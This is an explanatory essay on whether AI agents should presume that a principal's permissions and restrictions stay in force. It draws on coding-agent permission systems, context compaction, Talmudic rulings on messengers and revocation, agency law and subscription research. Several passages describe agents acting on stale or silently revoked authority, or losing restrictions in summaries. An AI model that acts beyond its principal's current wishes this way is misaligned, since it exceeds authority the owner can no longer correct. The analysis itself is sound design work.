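# Whether an AI agent should presume that a permission or instruction remains in force

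## What it means for a permission or instruction to remain in force

An AI agent is software that acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. It may pay bills, send messages, edit files or run other programs, usually with a large language model choosing the steps. Some agents now work for hours or return to the same job over weeks, so they often act on something the principal said much earlier, when the facts were different and the principal's wishes may have been too.

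Suppose the owner of a small shop tells an agent to pay a supplier's invoices up to $2,500 without asking, and to email no customer until she has approved the text. That week she reads and approves a draft announcing a sale, and the agent sends it. Seven weeks later, the supplier sends an invoice for $1,900 with new bank details. By then the owner has hired a bookkeeper and the sales campaign is over. The agent also has a thank-you note ready to send to everyone who bought something. The owner has told it nothing more about payments or emails.

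A grant is any act by which a principal permits or instructs an agent to do something, and the owner has made three. Her yes to the sale announcement was a one-off approval, which covered a single proposed action and ended once the email had gone out. The instruction about invoices is a standing permission, which covers a class of future actions without the agent having to ask again. The instruction about emails is a standing restriction, which forbids a class of actions, or requires approval before each of them, until the principal lifts it.

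Software companies already distinguish between one-off and standing grants in their products. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, lets users approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies "side constraints", which are similar to standing restrictions but slightly broader because they include style preferences. In the paper's example, a user wants Sarah told that the user will be late, but also wants to see a draft before anything is sent "from now on". Under the paper's definition, the constraint holds until the user revises or revokes it, or its scope ends.

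Scope means the actions, objects, purposes and conditions that a grant covers. Principals rarely state all of these. The owner named an action (paying), an object (this supplier's invoices) and a condition (the $2,500 limit). She did not say that the limit applied to each invoice, though she presumably meant it to, and she gave no purpose.

A grant can end by revocation, when the principal withdraws it. *Delegation Rights*, a 2026 paper on software that acts inside people's online accounts, sets a fairly demanding standard, under which revocation should cancel the software's active credentials and stop pending automated actions while leaving the person's account open. By that standard, if an owner says "stop paying them" while tomorrow's transfer is in a queue, the permission has ended but the transfer still needs to be stopped. Revocation also can't undo past actions, such as sending an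 email that customers have already read.

A grant can also lapse, which means that it ends without being revoked because its time, task or purpose has ended. Lapse is much harder to see than revocation, because it can depend on a reason that the owner's words don't reveal. If she wanted to check emails because the sale prices kept changing, her restriction probably lapsed with the sale, but if she wanted to check them because an earlier message had embarrassed her, it did not.

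### Coverage, continuation and record

The question "Does the agent still have permission?" combines three others: whether the grant ever covered this action, whether it is still in force, and whether the agent has an accurate record of it.

The new bank details first raise the question of what the permission covered. The owner let the agent pay the supplier, but she may not have let it send money to an account she has never seen. If she didn't, her permission never covered this payment, and whether it is still in force doesn't matter. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a technical design for checking an agent's authority at the moment it acts, holds that an approval for a specific operation no longer counts once a consequential detail of that operation changes. The agent may then request a new decision on the current facts. So an owner who had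 approved $1,900 to the old account would not have approved $1,900 to the new one. A standing permission is less clear-cut, because someone has to decide whether "the supplier's invoices" covered the account the money goes to.

Hiring the bookkeeper raises the question of continuation. The owner's instruction is worded as before, but the bookkeeper may now be responsible for paying the invoices, for checking the ones the agent pays, or only for the tax returns. The agent cannot find out which by testing whether it can still get into the bank account. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about credentials, the keys or tokens that a program presents to gain access. A credential can be valid even though another agent has spent the whole authorised sum, an earlier attempt at the same action has succeeded, or the principal has revoked the grant. If the bookkeeper paid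 the $1,900 yesterday, the agent's login still works and its general permission may well stand, but the debt has already been paid.

An agent can also cause this problem by itself. Conventional payment software recognises a repeated request by its fixed identifier. An agent whose payment times out may replan the job, split the sum in two or switch to another tool, so the second attempt no longer matches the first.

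How long a credential lasts is a poor guide to how long the permission behind it remains in force. A token may outlast the task it was issued for, or expire halfway through a task that the principal still wants done. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "authorization decay" for authority that was once valid but has become stale, excessive or ambiguous, for instance because the task is complete, the user has changed the instructions or the material has become more sensitive.

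Whether a permission or instruction is in force is also separate from whether the agent's records show it as in force. Suppose the owner revoked the payment permission in another conversation, and the agent handling this invoice never received the message. The permission has ended, but the agent's notes still show it as live. Or suppose the email restriction still stands but has dropped out of the notes. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, describes several ways that records can mislead an agent. A cached credential can give access long after the user meant it to lapse, and a summary from months ago can override fresh evidence because the agent's search ranks it higher. The survey treats the authority of a stored item (what permits it to influence an action) separately from its scope (which user, task, tool or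 period it belongs to), which is sensible because a note can be genuine and still belong to a different job.

The separation matters because the two problems have different remedies. Better storage would repair a faulty record, but it would not help when an owner has changed her mind and told nobody. An agent with a word-for-word transcript of the first conversation can tell from it what she said that day, but not whether she still wants the same thing.

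### What a presumption is

The agent will often have no evidence either way about whether a permission or instruction is still in force. It must still choose what to do with the invoice, and leaving it unpaid is also a choice. It therefore needs a rule for acting without evidence, which lawyers and philosophers call a presumption.

*Presumptions as Moral Heuristics* (Crummey, 2025) describes presumptions as practical instructions to act as if some state of affairs holds until the evidence for acting otherwise reaches a required level. Courts, for example, presume that a regularly solemnised marriage is valid, that an accused person is innocent, and that someone who has been missing for a certain number of years is dead. According to Mendonca's *Presunciones*, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's influential 1983 essay, "On Presumption", holds that legal presumptions compel people to take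 something as true under given conditions.

A presumption about the supplier's invoices would therefore need a triggering condition (the owner gave the permission), an assumption (the permission still stands), and a burden of proof on whoever claims the permission has ended. It would also need a standard for how much evidence is enough to meet that burden. The owner's own word would surely be enough, and a remark from the bookkeeper might be. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, but a presumption doesn't have to set the standard that high.

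An agent can presume that a permission remains in force without having found that nothing has changed. A court that presumes a missing man dead has not discovered that he died. Likewise, an agent that makes a payment because it presumes the owner's permission still holds has learned nothing about her present wishes, and it would mislead her or another agent if it reported the permission as "confirmed". The presumption applies only while there is doubt. If the agent knows that the owner renewed or cancelled the permission this morning, it should act on that knowledge.

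In the case of the missing man, the passage of time supports a presumption that a state of affairs has ended, so a presumption need not favour the way things were. An agent could likewise presume that a permission has ended after a month unless the owner shows otherwise. The choice determines which owners are worse off when they say nothing. If the agent presumes that the permission stands, an owner who has changed her mind without saying so gets an unwanted transfer. If the agent presumes that it has ended, an owner who has not changed her mind gets an interruption or a late invoice.

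### How agents come to act on old grants

An agent that kept nothing from one task to the next would rarely face this problem, but current agents keep a good deal. Coding agents, which write and run software, are the clearest example because their makers document in detail how this works.

The clearest case of a permission remaining in force is a stored rule. When Claude Code, the coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, needs permission to run a command, the user can answer "Yes", or "Yes, and don't ask again" for commands of that kind. According to Anthropic, for some types of action the second answer saves a rule in a settings file, and the rule applies to future sessions anywhere in the same project. But permission to modify files ends with the session. Users can view and remove their saved rules.

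The program around the model enforces these rules, whereas an instruction typed into the conversation only shapes what the model tries to do. If the shop owner types "email no customer until I have approved the text" into the chat, the instruction works only if the model still has it and follows it. A rule in the software that made the program stop and ask before emailing a customer would work even if the model had lost the instruction or ignored it.

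According to Anthropic's *Manage sessions*, a session that is stopped and later resumed gets back its conversation, any goal that was still active and any scheduled tasks that have not expired. In some cases it also gets back the permission mode, which sets how often the program asks for permission. One exception is the mode that skips permission prompts, which a user who resumes from the terminal has to switch on again. "Allow for this session" grants carry over when the user branches the conversation inside the running program, but not when the user forks it into a separate process. Both copies contain everything the principal said in the original conversation, so the difference cannot reflect a difference in what she wanted.

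The two kinds of record are also kept for different lengths of time. Claude Code keeps transcripts for 30 days by default, so seven weeks after a user saves a permission rule, the conversation in which she explained her reasons may be gone, while the rule is still in its file.

Scheduled runs routinely rely on permissions granted earlier, since a recurring task would be of little use if it stopped for approval every morning. Anthropic advises users of its desktop app to run a new task once, watch for permission prompts and choose "always allow" for each, so that later runs skip most of the prompts. A task due at 9 a.m. may not run until 11 p.m. if the computer was asleep all day. Anthropic says that runs on its own servers have no approval prompts, so they rely on whatever access the user set up beforehand.

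Agents often delegate part of a job to a separate agent, called a subagent, which puts more distance between the principal and the action. In Claude Code, a subagent normally inherits most of the main agent's tools, but Anthropic removes the tool for asking the user a question. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, lets background subagents use any tool permission the user has already granted in the session. They cannot request new permissions, and the software automatically refuses anything the user has not already approved. This prevents a subagent from extending its authority to new tools, but it does not help when an inherited permission has gone stale, because the subagent still has the permission and cannot ask the person who gave it.

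The last route is compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a conversation grows too long, the software replaces the older part with a shorter summary. In the system that Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes, Claude writes this summary itself. The agent then works from the summary and whatever recent messages remain, so any permission or restriction the summary omits is effectively gone from the agent's record. Anthropic warns users that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may be lost, and advises them to put lasting rules in a project file. After compaction, Anthropic's software reloads the instruction file in the project's main folder, but it summarizes rules from files in subfolders along with everything else.

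Restrictions are especially easy to lose in these summaries. Wang and colleagues point out that the systems that write them prioritize the task's goal, current state, and next steps. A task still seems complete without its side constraints. A summary of the shop's correspondence could include the instruction to thank the sale customers and a list of their addresses, omit that the owner wanted to see the text first, and still read as a good summary. Most of the constraints that Wang and colleagues tested were lost in summarization.

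### Three rules

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) compares two extremes, giving the agent full access for the session without ever revisiting the grant and making it seek confirmation at every step. Most serious proposals fall between the two and can be reduced to three rules.

- **Presumed continuation**: a grant stands until there is evidence that it has ended (in Jewish law, *chazaka* is a presumption of this kind).
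- **Periodic reconfirmation**: a grant ends after a set time unless the principal renews it.
- **Change-triggered check**: a grant stands until something it rested on changes, and the agent must then ask.

All the rules allow the agent to pay an ordinary invoice in the second week, provided the renewal period has not ended by then, and all forbid payment once the agent knows that the owner has revoked the permission. They differ in week seven, when the bank details change. Under presumed continuation, the new details are not in themselves evidence that the owner has withdrawn the permission, although they may put this payment outside its scope. With a monthly renewal, the permission ended weeks ago, regardless of the bank details. Under the change-triggered check, the agent should ask about the new details if it notices them and if the permission rested on the old account. A change in the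 agent itself may also count. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* examines whether a grant still holds once the system has a different model or memory from the one the principal authorised.

Permissions and restrictions may need different rules, because the agent can do less when a permission expires and more when a restriction does. The owner gave one of each in the same conversation, and a single rule would be simpler for her to remember. But if both expired after a month without renewal, then in week seven the agent would have to ask before paying the $1,900 and could send the thank-you note to every customer on the list without showing it to anyone.

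## The case for presuming that a grant continues

When the shop owner told her agent to pay the supplier's invoices up to $2,500, she was deciding about invoices that did not exist yet. She could have approved them one at a time and chose not to. An agent that treats her permission as doubtful after a few weeks disregards part of that choice. The philosopher Michael Bratman made a similar point about people's own plans in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). People have limited time to think, so they settle some questions in advance, and they would settle very little if they reconsidered their plans every morning.

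If the agent asks again, the owner also loses much of what she gained by delegating. To answer properly, she has to open the invoice, recall the terms and decide, which is most of the work of paying it herself. If the agent asks often, she will probably start approving its requests without reading them.

An owner knows when she has changed her mind, whereas the agent can only guess or ask. If the agent has permission to pay a supplier's weekly invoices but checks each time, it asks 52 questions a year, nearly all of them about a permission that has not changed. The owner can stop the payments with one message. Legal scholars, following Guido Calabresi, often argue that a loss should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the person who can prevent it at the lowest cost. On this view, an owner who changes her mind and tells nobody should bear the cost of the unwanted payment.

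The rabbis who developed Jewish law worked through the same problem with human agents, some of whom travelled for weeks with no way to ask whether anything had changed. Their rulings are useful here because they separate the question of whether the human agent may go ahead from the question of who suffers if the authority had ended.

### The messenger and the old husband

Under Jewish law, a husband ends a marriage by giving his wife a document called a get, which he may send with a messenger. The get has no effect if he dies before it arrives. His wife is then a widow, and if he left no children, she must marry his brother or obtain a formal release from him before she can marry anyone else. A messenger who unknowingly delivers a dead man's get could therefore lead her into a forbidden marriage.

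In Gittin 3:3, the Mishnah, a collection of rabbinic law from around 200 CE, considers a messenger carrying a get (a bill of divorce) from a husband who was old or sick when the messenger left. The messenger should deliver it "on the presumption that he is still alive", in the translation printed in the *Babylonian Talmud*, which combines the Mishnah with several centuries of later rabbinic debate. The same rule applies when a priest goes abroad. If his wife does not come from a priestly family, she may eat terumah, the share of the crop that farmers owe to priests, only while he lives, but she goes on eating it in his absence. If someone sends a sin-offering to the Temple from abroad, the priests sacrifice it on the presumption that the sender is alive.

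All three rulings apply chazaka, the presumption that an established status continues until a change is known. Rashi, the eleventh-century French commentator whose notes accompany the text in the Steinsaltz Center's *Gittin Daf 28a*, explains that the messenger can rely on this presumption because the husband was alive when the messenger left him.

Rava, a fourth-century Babylonian rabbi, argued that the rule covered only a man under eighty with an ordinary illness, because most sick people recover and most dying people die. His colleague Abaye produced an early text that extended the presumption to a husband of a hundred. The Talmud treats this as a refutation, then adds that a man that old is exceptional and may well go on living. Codified Jewish law kept Rava's exception for a husband who was dying when the messenger left him. If the messenger delivers the get in that case, nobody can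 be sure whether the woman is a divorcee or a widow.

So the presumption can survive a fair amount of risk, but not once change has become more likely than not. An agent could reason the same way. If the owner said in March that she would almost certainly drop the supplier by the end of April, the agent has little reason in May to presume that her permission still stands.

The next passage of the Mishnah keeps the presumption of life in place even when a person is in grave danger. Rabbi Elazar ben Perata taught that people in a besieged town, passengers on a storm-tossed ship and a man on trial for his life are all presumed alive. But once the besiegers capture the town, the ship goes missing or guards lead the man out to execution, nobody may presume either life or death, and whichever rule is stricter applies. A priest's wife from a non-priestly family must then stop eating terumah, because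 her husband may be dead. A priest's daughter who married a non-priest may not go back to eating her father's terumah, because her husband may be alive.

This middle position would suit an agent that learns of a serious event but not its outcome. For example, if the agent reads that the shop has gone into insolvency proceedings, it could hold the supplier's payment without telling the supplier that the arrangement is over.

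### "Has died" and "may die"

Another early teaching seems to contradict the Mishnah. If a priest gives his wife a get that takes effect one hour before his death, she must stop eating terumah immediately, since that hour may already have begun. Yet the wife of the priest who went abroad may go on eating it. Both cases depend on whether the husband will still be alive, so the rabbis needed to explain why only one of the women may eat terumah.

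Rabbah, another Babylonian rabbi, first compared the priest's get with the messenger's. A woman who gives up terumah can eat something else, but a messenger has no substitute for the presumption that the husband is alive. *Iyun in Gittin*, a lesson series from the Israeli religious college Yeshivat Har Etzion, reports Rashi's explanation that if people worried about the husband's death, no one would ever send a get, and wives would stay tied to absent husbands. This is an early form of the argument that constant doubt defeats the purpose of delegating.

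The Talmud rejects the lack of another option as a full explanation, because the Mishnah also lets the wife of a travelling priest rely on the presumption, and she can usually eat something else. According to the discussion in the Steinsaltz Center text, the Mishnah needed all three examples. With the get alone, readers might have confined the rule to cases where there was no other option. With only the get and terumah, they might have thought the presumption too weak to justify a sacrifice that could be improper. The rabbis therefore allowed people to presume continuation even when they could have acted more cautiously.

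Rava answered that people disregard the chance that the husband has died but consider the chance that he will die. The travelling priest's wife is asking whether her husband is alive now. The woman with the unusual get has to consider her husband's future death, because its timing determines whether the get has already taken effect. After further objections, Rava conceded that earlier rabbis had disagreed about the future risk, but he maintained that they all disregarded the possibility that the absent man was already dead.

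One objection is that if a man may die within the next hour, then once the hour has passed one should presumably worry that he did. A reader raised this with the Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham, who replied that the logic is apparently halakhic (a matter of Jewish law) and not probabilistic. He suggested that because everyone certainly dies at some point, no presumption can establish that a living person will not die. Designers of AI agents can therefore learn from the distinction which doubts the rabbis allowed people to act on, but not how often principals change their minds.

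One ruling applies the distinction to a person's choice, which is closer to the case of a principal's wishes. Yeshivat Har Etzion recounts that Menachem of Joigny, a medieval French rabbi, considered a young girl whose father had gone abroad. He ruled that she could not marry in the meantime because her father might use his power to betroth her to someone. The eighteenth-century rabbi Yechezkel Landau explained in his *Noda Bi-Yehuda* that chazaka can settle what is true now but not what will happen later.

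Landau's principle is useful for scheduled payments. An agent that pays an invoice today relies on the owner's permission as it stands today. If it schedules a transfer for the end of next month, today's presumption does not cover the day the money leaves. On that day, the agent would have to check for any message from the owner before presuming again that the permission continues.

### A cancellation the human agent never hears

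Death ends a human agent's authority automatically. The rabbis treated revocation separately, and here the question is what the principal wants.

Farmers had to set terumah aside before anyone could eat the rest of the crop, and an owner could permit a member of his household to do it for him. According to Mishnah Terumot 3:4, if the owner cancels the permission before the separation, the produce does not become terumah, but a later cancellation has no effect. The commentary printed with *Mishnayos Terumos Perek 3 Mishnah 4* places the cancellation after the human agent has left the owner's presence. On that reading, a cancellation counts even if the agent has not heard about it, so he may set produce aside in good faith after his authority has ended, and the household may then eat a crop it is not yet allowed to eat.

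Two third-century rabbis disagreed about whether words alone could cancel an earlier statement. Hadran's *Kiddushin 59*, a study edition of Kiddushin 59a-b, gives two versions of the dispute. In one, a woman accepts money for a betrothal that will begin in thirty days, then changes her mind before it begins. In the other, she appoints a human agent to accept a betrothal for her, then retracts the appointment. Rabbi Yohanan held that words were enough, so she could retract in either case. In the version about the agent, Reish Lakish held that they were not.

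Rabbi Yohanan cited the terumah rule against Reish Lakish. Rava defended Reish Lakish by supposing that the owner in that case had separated the terumah himself, so that an action, not words, had cancelled the permission. The defence failed in the case of a husband who sends word after his messenger that the get is void, because the husband only speaks and the Mishnah still accepts the cancellation. The Talmud declares Reish Lakish refuted and follows Rabbi Yohanan.

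In the medieval commentaries printed in the Steinsaltz Center's *Kiddushin Daf 59b*, Rashi takes the woman to have retracted either in the human agent's presence or out of it. Tosafot, a collection of commentaries by Rashi's successors, argues that she must have retracted without telling him. If she had told him, there would have been nothing to dispute, since nobody thinks that appointing an agent takes away the power to dismiss him. On Tosafot's reading, the whole dispute is about a human agent who does not know that his authority has ended. The ruling protects the woman who changed her mind, and the disappointed man bears the loss, although neither he nor the human agent could have known of the change.

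Under codified Jewish law, a messenger carrying a get (a bill of divorce) need not suspect that the husband has cancelled it. He delivers it, and the woman may remarry. If it later emerges that the husband cancelled the get before it reached her, she must leave her second husband, and the children of that marriage are barred from marrying most other Jews, even though the messenger acted properly. Similarly, even if designers decide that an AI agent acts properly when it relies on a standing permission, they must still decide who pays for a transfer it makes after the owner has withdrawn that permission.

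The rabbis required plain words for a cancellation. The *Babylonian Talmud* tells of Giddal bar Re'ilai, who sent a messenger to his wife with a get, or bill of divorce. The messenger found her at her loom and agreed to come back the next day. When Giddal heard this, he exclaimed, evidently relieved, "Blessed be He who is good and does good!" Rava thought that this cancelled the get, and Abaye disagreed. The law follows Abaye. According to the Steinsaltz Center's *Gittin 34a-b* (2016), one medieval commentator traced the dispute to the principle that unspoken thoughts have no legal effect. A later rabbi, Uziel Moshe Rothstein, suggested that Abaye would accept such a hint in most matters, but insisted on plain words here because the husband had started with a plain instruction.

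If the shop owner wrote "glad that invoice hasn't gone out yet", her permission would remain in force under Abaye's standard. That would be a poor reason to pay the invoice a minute later, since the agent can ask what she meant.

Delay could also lead the rabbis to suspect that a husband had changed his mind, but mainly before he had finished the get and told someone to deliver it. Someone who finds a lost get should not hand it over, because the husband may have had it written and then thought better of it. If he had said "give it", however, people may deliver it even after a long time, according to Sefaria's *Gittin 27a-b* (2023). In the summary on Dafyomi.co.il, Reish Lakish reads Rabbi Shimon as accepting a get written by day and signed that night, but not one signed over the following ten days, because the husband might have made peace with his wife. For the shop's agent, a plan that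 the owner was still discussing seven weeks ago likewise deserves more doubt than a permission she actually gave.

### Rabban Gamliel's ban

Mishnah Gittin 4:1 (translated by Christine Hayes in the Posen Library's *Mishnah Gittin*) lets a husband cancel a get, or bill of divorce, by catching up with the messenger or sending a second messenger after him. He may also tell his wife, directly or through someone else, before the get arrives. Once she holds it, he can no longer cancel it. Each method informs either the person about to deliver the get or the person about to rely on it.

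According to Gittin 4:2, a husband could once cancel a get (a bill of divorce) without telling his wife or the agent delivering it, by convening a court wherever he happened to be. Rabban Gamliel the Elder, a leading rabbi of the first century, banned the practice for the public good.

Hadran's *Gittin 33* describes how later rabbis disagreed about the harm Rabban Gamliel wanted to prevent. Rabbi Yohanan was thinking of a wife who doesn't hear of the cancellation, remarries and has children while her first marriage is still in force. He assumed that a husband needed only two people present to cancel, and that so few witnesses would attract little notice. Reish Lakish required three, and believed that the wife would then hear of it. He thought Rabban Gamliel was protecting women who would refuse to remarry for fear that their husbands had cancelled the get somewhere.

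Reish Lakish's explanation matters for standing permissions because it shows that the possibility of secret revocation does harm even when nobody has revoked anything. If a principal can end a permission without the agent hearing of it, every permission is a little doubtful, and a careful agent has a reason to keep asking. A principal who wants to avoid those questions needs a way to revoke that reliably reaches the agent. The husband had to send someone down the road after his messenger, but with software, a "stop" that the owner gives in one conversation could halt every running task.

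Rabban Gamliel's ban put the duty to communicate on the husband, but the rabbis disagreed about what happened if he ignored it. Rabbi Yehuda HaNasi held that his cancellation still worked. Rabban Shimon ben Gamliel held that it failed, since otherwise the court's decree would have no force. The second view would allow a woman to remarry when under biblical law she still had a husband. The Talmud answers that every man betroths subject to the rabbis' consent, and that they can withdraw it retroactively and dissolve the marriage.

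According to one report, Rabbi Yehuda HaNasi abandoned his own view in an actual case, but Rav Nahman ruled in favour of that view and the *Babylonian Talmud* accepts his ruling. Under codified law, the court flogs the husband for the danger he has created, but his cancellation stands. So the rabbis blamed the principal for an unheard revocation without making him bear the loss, and his wife could still lose her second marriage because of something he did in another town.

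A related dispute concerns people in a position like that of an AI agent's subagents. A husband tells ten people to write a get for his wife, then cancels the instruction in front of only some of them. In the discussion Hadran presents, Rabbi Yehuda HaNasi allowed this. On one explanation, he thought the others kept their authority, so any get they wrote would be valid. Rabban Shimon ben Gamliel required all ten to be present. On the same explanation, he thought cancelling the instruction for some cancelled it for everyone, so the rest might unknowingly write an invalid get and the wife might remarry while still married. An owner who tells one subagent to stop could cause the same confusion unless the software defines whether the others must stop too and notifies them.

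The cases also show that someone who may keep acting until he learns of a cancellation has a reason to avoid learning of it. Rabbi Yoshiya of Usha obtained a divorce instruction from an unwilling husband and told five elders to hide while they wrote the get, so that the husband could not find them and cancel it. In Gittin 34a, Rav Yehudah twice forced a man to give a get, and the man cancelled it both times. Rav Yehudah forced him a third time and told the witnesses to stuff their ears before writing it. These rabbis wanted to free women from husbands who kept going back on a divorce. An AI agent with a deadline has no such excuse for leaving the owner's latest message unread until the transfer has gone out. Even if it may presume that its permission continues, it should at least check for waiting messages before it acts.

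### Powers of attorney and consent to data processing

Under the common law, American courts also generally presume that an agency relationship continues once someone proves that it existed, and whoever says that it ended has to prove it. Suppose a supplier sues a shop over goods ordered by the shop's long-standing buyer, and the owner replies that she dismissed him a week before the order. She has to prove the dismissal. Even that may not be enough if she never told the supplier, which can usually rely on the buyer's apparent authority until it has reason to doubt that authority.

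This presumption has limits. The *Restatement (Second) of Agency* (1958), an influential summary of American law, treats authority with no stated term as ending after a reasonable time.

The Uniform Power of Attorney Act covers documents in which a principal authorises another person to manage property or money. The Uniform Law Commission published it in 2006 as a model for state legislatures, and more than half of US states have adopted it. Under section 110(c), unless the document provides otherwise, the human agent may use the authority until it terminates, "notwithstanding a lapse of time" since the principal signed. Other events can still end the authority, including revocation, the principal's death and the accomplishment of the purpose, so a ten-year-old power of attorney may well have ended for a reason other than its age.

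Section 110(d) of the Act also protects a human agent, or anyone else, who acts in good faith without actually knowing that the authority has ended, and it makes what they do binding on the principal. Section 119 protects people who deal with the human agent, so a bank that accepts a notarised power of attorney in good faith, without actually knowing that it has ended, may treat it as still in effect. If a principal revokes her son's authority on Monday and tells nobody, she will probably have to honour a sale he makes on Tuesday.

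In Kiddushin 59b, a retraction the human agent hasn't heard about voids his act and leaves the other party with the loss. The Act puts that loss on the principal, which fits the argument about the cheapest cost avoider much better. Under the Act, a good-faith transaction can bind the principal's heirs even if it is made after her death. By contrast, the messenger's get has no effect if the husband has died, however careful the messenger was.

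Neither section makes an AI system an agent under the Act, which covers authority given to a "person", a term that includes companies but not software. Continued authority also doesn't excuse every use of it. Section 114 requires a human agent to follow the principal's reasonable expectations as far as the agent actually knows them, and otherwise to act in the principal's best interest. A son who knows that his mother now wants to keep her house should not sell it merely because she has left the document in force.

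European data-protection law offers weaker support. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets no specific time limit on consent to the use of personal data. In Guidelines 05/2020, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection regulators, says that how long consent lasts depends on the context, the scope of the original consent and the person's expectations. The guidelines add that consent stops being valid if the organisation's use of the data changes considerably, and they recommend refreshing it at appropriate intervals as good practice. They therefore reject a fixed expiry date but do not endorse a general presumption that consent continues.

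Article 7(3) of the GDPR lets people withdraw consent at any time and requires withdrawal to be as easy as giving consent. The same condition makes sense for any rule that expects a principal to speak up. If the shop owner granted her permission with one click but has to search through four settings screens to remove it, her silence is much weaker evidence of what she wants.

### Facts about the world and changes of mind

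The analogy with the old husband has a weakness, because the agent learns less from silence than the messenger does. The husband's death would have witnesses, and news of it would usually travel, even if slowly, so hearing no such news is some evidence that he is alive. The shop owner can stop wanting the supplier paid without anyone else knowing. If she changed her mind and forgot about the payments, the agent would still hear nothing from her.

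A good reply is that a revocable grant puts the burden of speaking on the principal. Unlike a dead husband, who cannot send word of his death, the owner can say that she has changed her mind, and only she can. Because her wishes are hidden, the agent's guesses are worse, but the case for relying on her to speak is also stronger. The rabbis extended their presumption in this way, holding that the messenger need not suspect a cancellation any more than a death. They also did not count a silent change of heart as a cancellation. On that approach, an agent that pays while the owner privately regrets the arrangement has acted with authority, even if it has not done what she would have liked.

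The reply depends on the owner remembering that the permission exists and on her message reaching the agent before it acts. She gave the permission seven weeks ago and may have forgotten it, especially if the agent has handled the invoices well and given her little reason to think about them.

Jewish law also limits the presumption for a status that people expect to change. Yeshivat Har Etzion reports the view of the *Penei Yehoshua*, an eighteenth-century commentary, that the presumption of life is an inferior kind of chazaka, "not a true presumption", because everyone eventually dies. On this view, the travelling priest's wife could keep eating terumah because of a second presumption, that what had been permitted to her remained permitted. Many later authorities disagreed and accepted the presumption of life over a short, undefined period. One of them apparently regarded even a couple of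 months as short.

A permission to pay for advertising during a spring sale is like the husband's life in that it is bound to end and only the date is uncertain. The invoice permission has no such built-in end, so the *Penei Yehoshua*'s objection applies less strongly to it. The couple of months should not carry over to either permission, because how long a traveller can be presumed alive does not indicate how long a shop keeps the same payment arrangements.

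The rabbis also did not apply the presumption when it put vulnerable people at risk. If captors take a man whose heir is a child, a relative may not manage the estate, because the man may be dead and the property may already belong to the child. Tosafot read this as a special strictness for orphans. Likewise, an argument that relies on the principal to speak up is weak when the person affected cannot do so, such as an owner in hospital or a customer whose money the agent is handling.

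Presumed continuation is harder to defend for an AI agent than for the messenger, for two reasons. The messenger delivered one document once, whereas an agent with a standing permission can repeat the same mistake every week until somebody notices. The messenger also often had no practical way to ask. Rashi's warning that nobody would ever send a get has little force for an agent that can reach the owner in seconds, so the case for not asking has to rest on saving her time and attention. That is a strong reason to pay a routine $1,900 invoice to the usual account without checking, but a weak one when a single question could prevent a payment that she cannot get back.

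## The case for letting permissions lapse unless renewed

When the agent presumes that its permission continues, the shop owner has to remember that she gave it, and seven weeks of trouble-free payments have given her little reason to. If the agent asked today whether to keep paying this supplier without checking, she might say yes at once, or she might say that the bookkeeper does that now. The agent cannot tell which answer she would give until somebody asks her.

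Under periodic reconfirmation, an owner's permission ends unless she renews it. The argument for this starts with how little an agent can learn from her silence. She may be silent because she is content, has forgotten the permission, or is in hospital. If she renews it, the agent has a recent, explicit statement from her.

An expiry date also works when neither the owner nor the agent is paying attention. Presumed continuation relies on the owner to notice that she no longer wants the payments, and a change-triggered check relies on the agent to notice that something has changed. If the supplier invoices weekly and the permission lasts 90 days, the agent can make at most 13 payments before it needs new approval, even if the owner has forgotten the arrangement. If a thief got hold of the agent's access a year later, the permission would already have ended.

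A mistake is also easier to find and fix when a permission lapses too early than when it lasts too long. If the permission lapses while the owner still wants it, the supplier complains about an unpaid invoice and she renews the permission. If it continues after she has stopped wanting it, the supplier gets its money and has no reason to complain. This argument holds only where a late payment is easy to put right, which is true of most invoices but not of, say, the premium on the shop's fire insurance.

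The argument that the owner is the cheapest cost avoider is also weaker when she forgets what she has permitted. The company that runs the agent has a list of every live permission and could remind her at almost no cost.

### Subscriptions that people forget to cancel

Subscriptions are good evidence of how long people let an arrangement run after they stop wanting it. A streaming service bills its customers every month until they cancel, so continuation is the default. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) identifies a moment when that default reverses, which is when a bank replaces a customer's payment card. The new card has a different expiry date and security code, and sometimes a different number, so the subscriber usually has to give each service the new details. If she does nothing, the subscription ends.

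The economists used American card transactions from August 2017 to December 2021 to study ten large subscription services. They followed about 635,000 subscriptions paid for with cards that banks replaced 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up. On average, a service lost about 2% of its original subscribers in an ordinary month and about 8% in each of the two months around a card replacement. The drop occurred at all ten services, although at some it was small.

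To check whether people had moved their subscriptions to another card, Einav and colleagues looked at petrol and grocery transactions, which people do not make by subscription. Both returned to their old level on the new card, so cardholders had not generally switched to a different account.

The economists estimated how much money the services made from customers' failure to act. They used two models because their data could not show why people had failed to act. One model assumes that in most months, subscribers don't think about the subscription. On average, subscribers had an 18% chance of making a real decision in a given month, or roughly one decision every five or six months. Compared with full attention, this inattention raised the services' revenue by 87% on average, with a range of 14% to 230% depending on the service. At the service with the largest effect, inattention lengthened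 the average subscription from 3.9 months to 14.2.

In the other model, subscribers pay attention every month but find cancelling a nuisance. The extra revenue in this model averages 120% and ranges from 17% to 259%. Making subscribers choose every six months would remove 45% of the extra revenue under the inattention model and 48% under the nuisance model.

The choice of model affects what the cancellations mean. If people had become inattentive, those who left when their card changed had probably stopped wanting the service some time before. If the cause was effort, some of them still liked the service, but not enough to type in a new card number. Einav and colleagues think inattention is probably the larger cause, but they call the evidence circumstantial. They cite a survey in which nearly 90% of consumers underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions.

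Their estimates also treat as fixed who signed up and what they paid. In a field experiment with a European newspaper, Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain found that people were less likely to subscribe when the subscription would renew automatically. Some people evidently expect to forget to cancel, and protect themselves by not subscribing. An owner who knows that she forgets things might likewise refuse to give an agent any permission without an end date, in which case letting permissions expire would lead her to delegate more.

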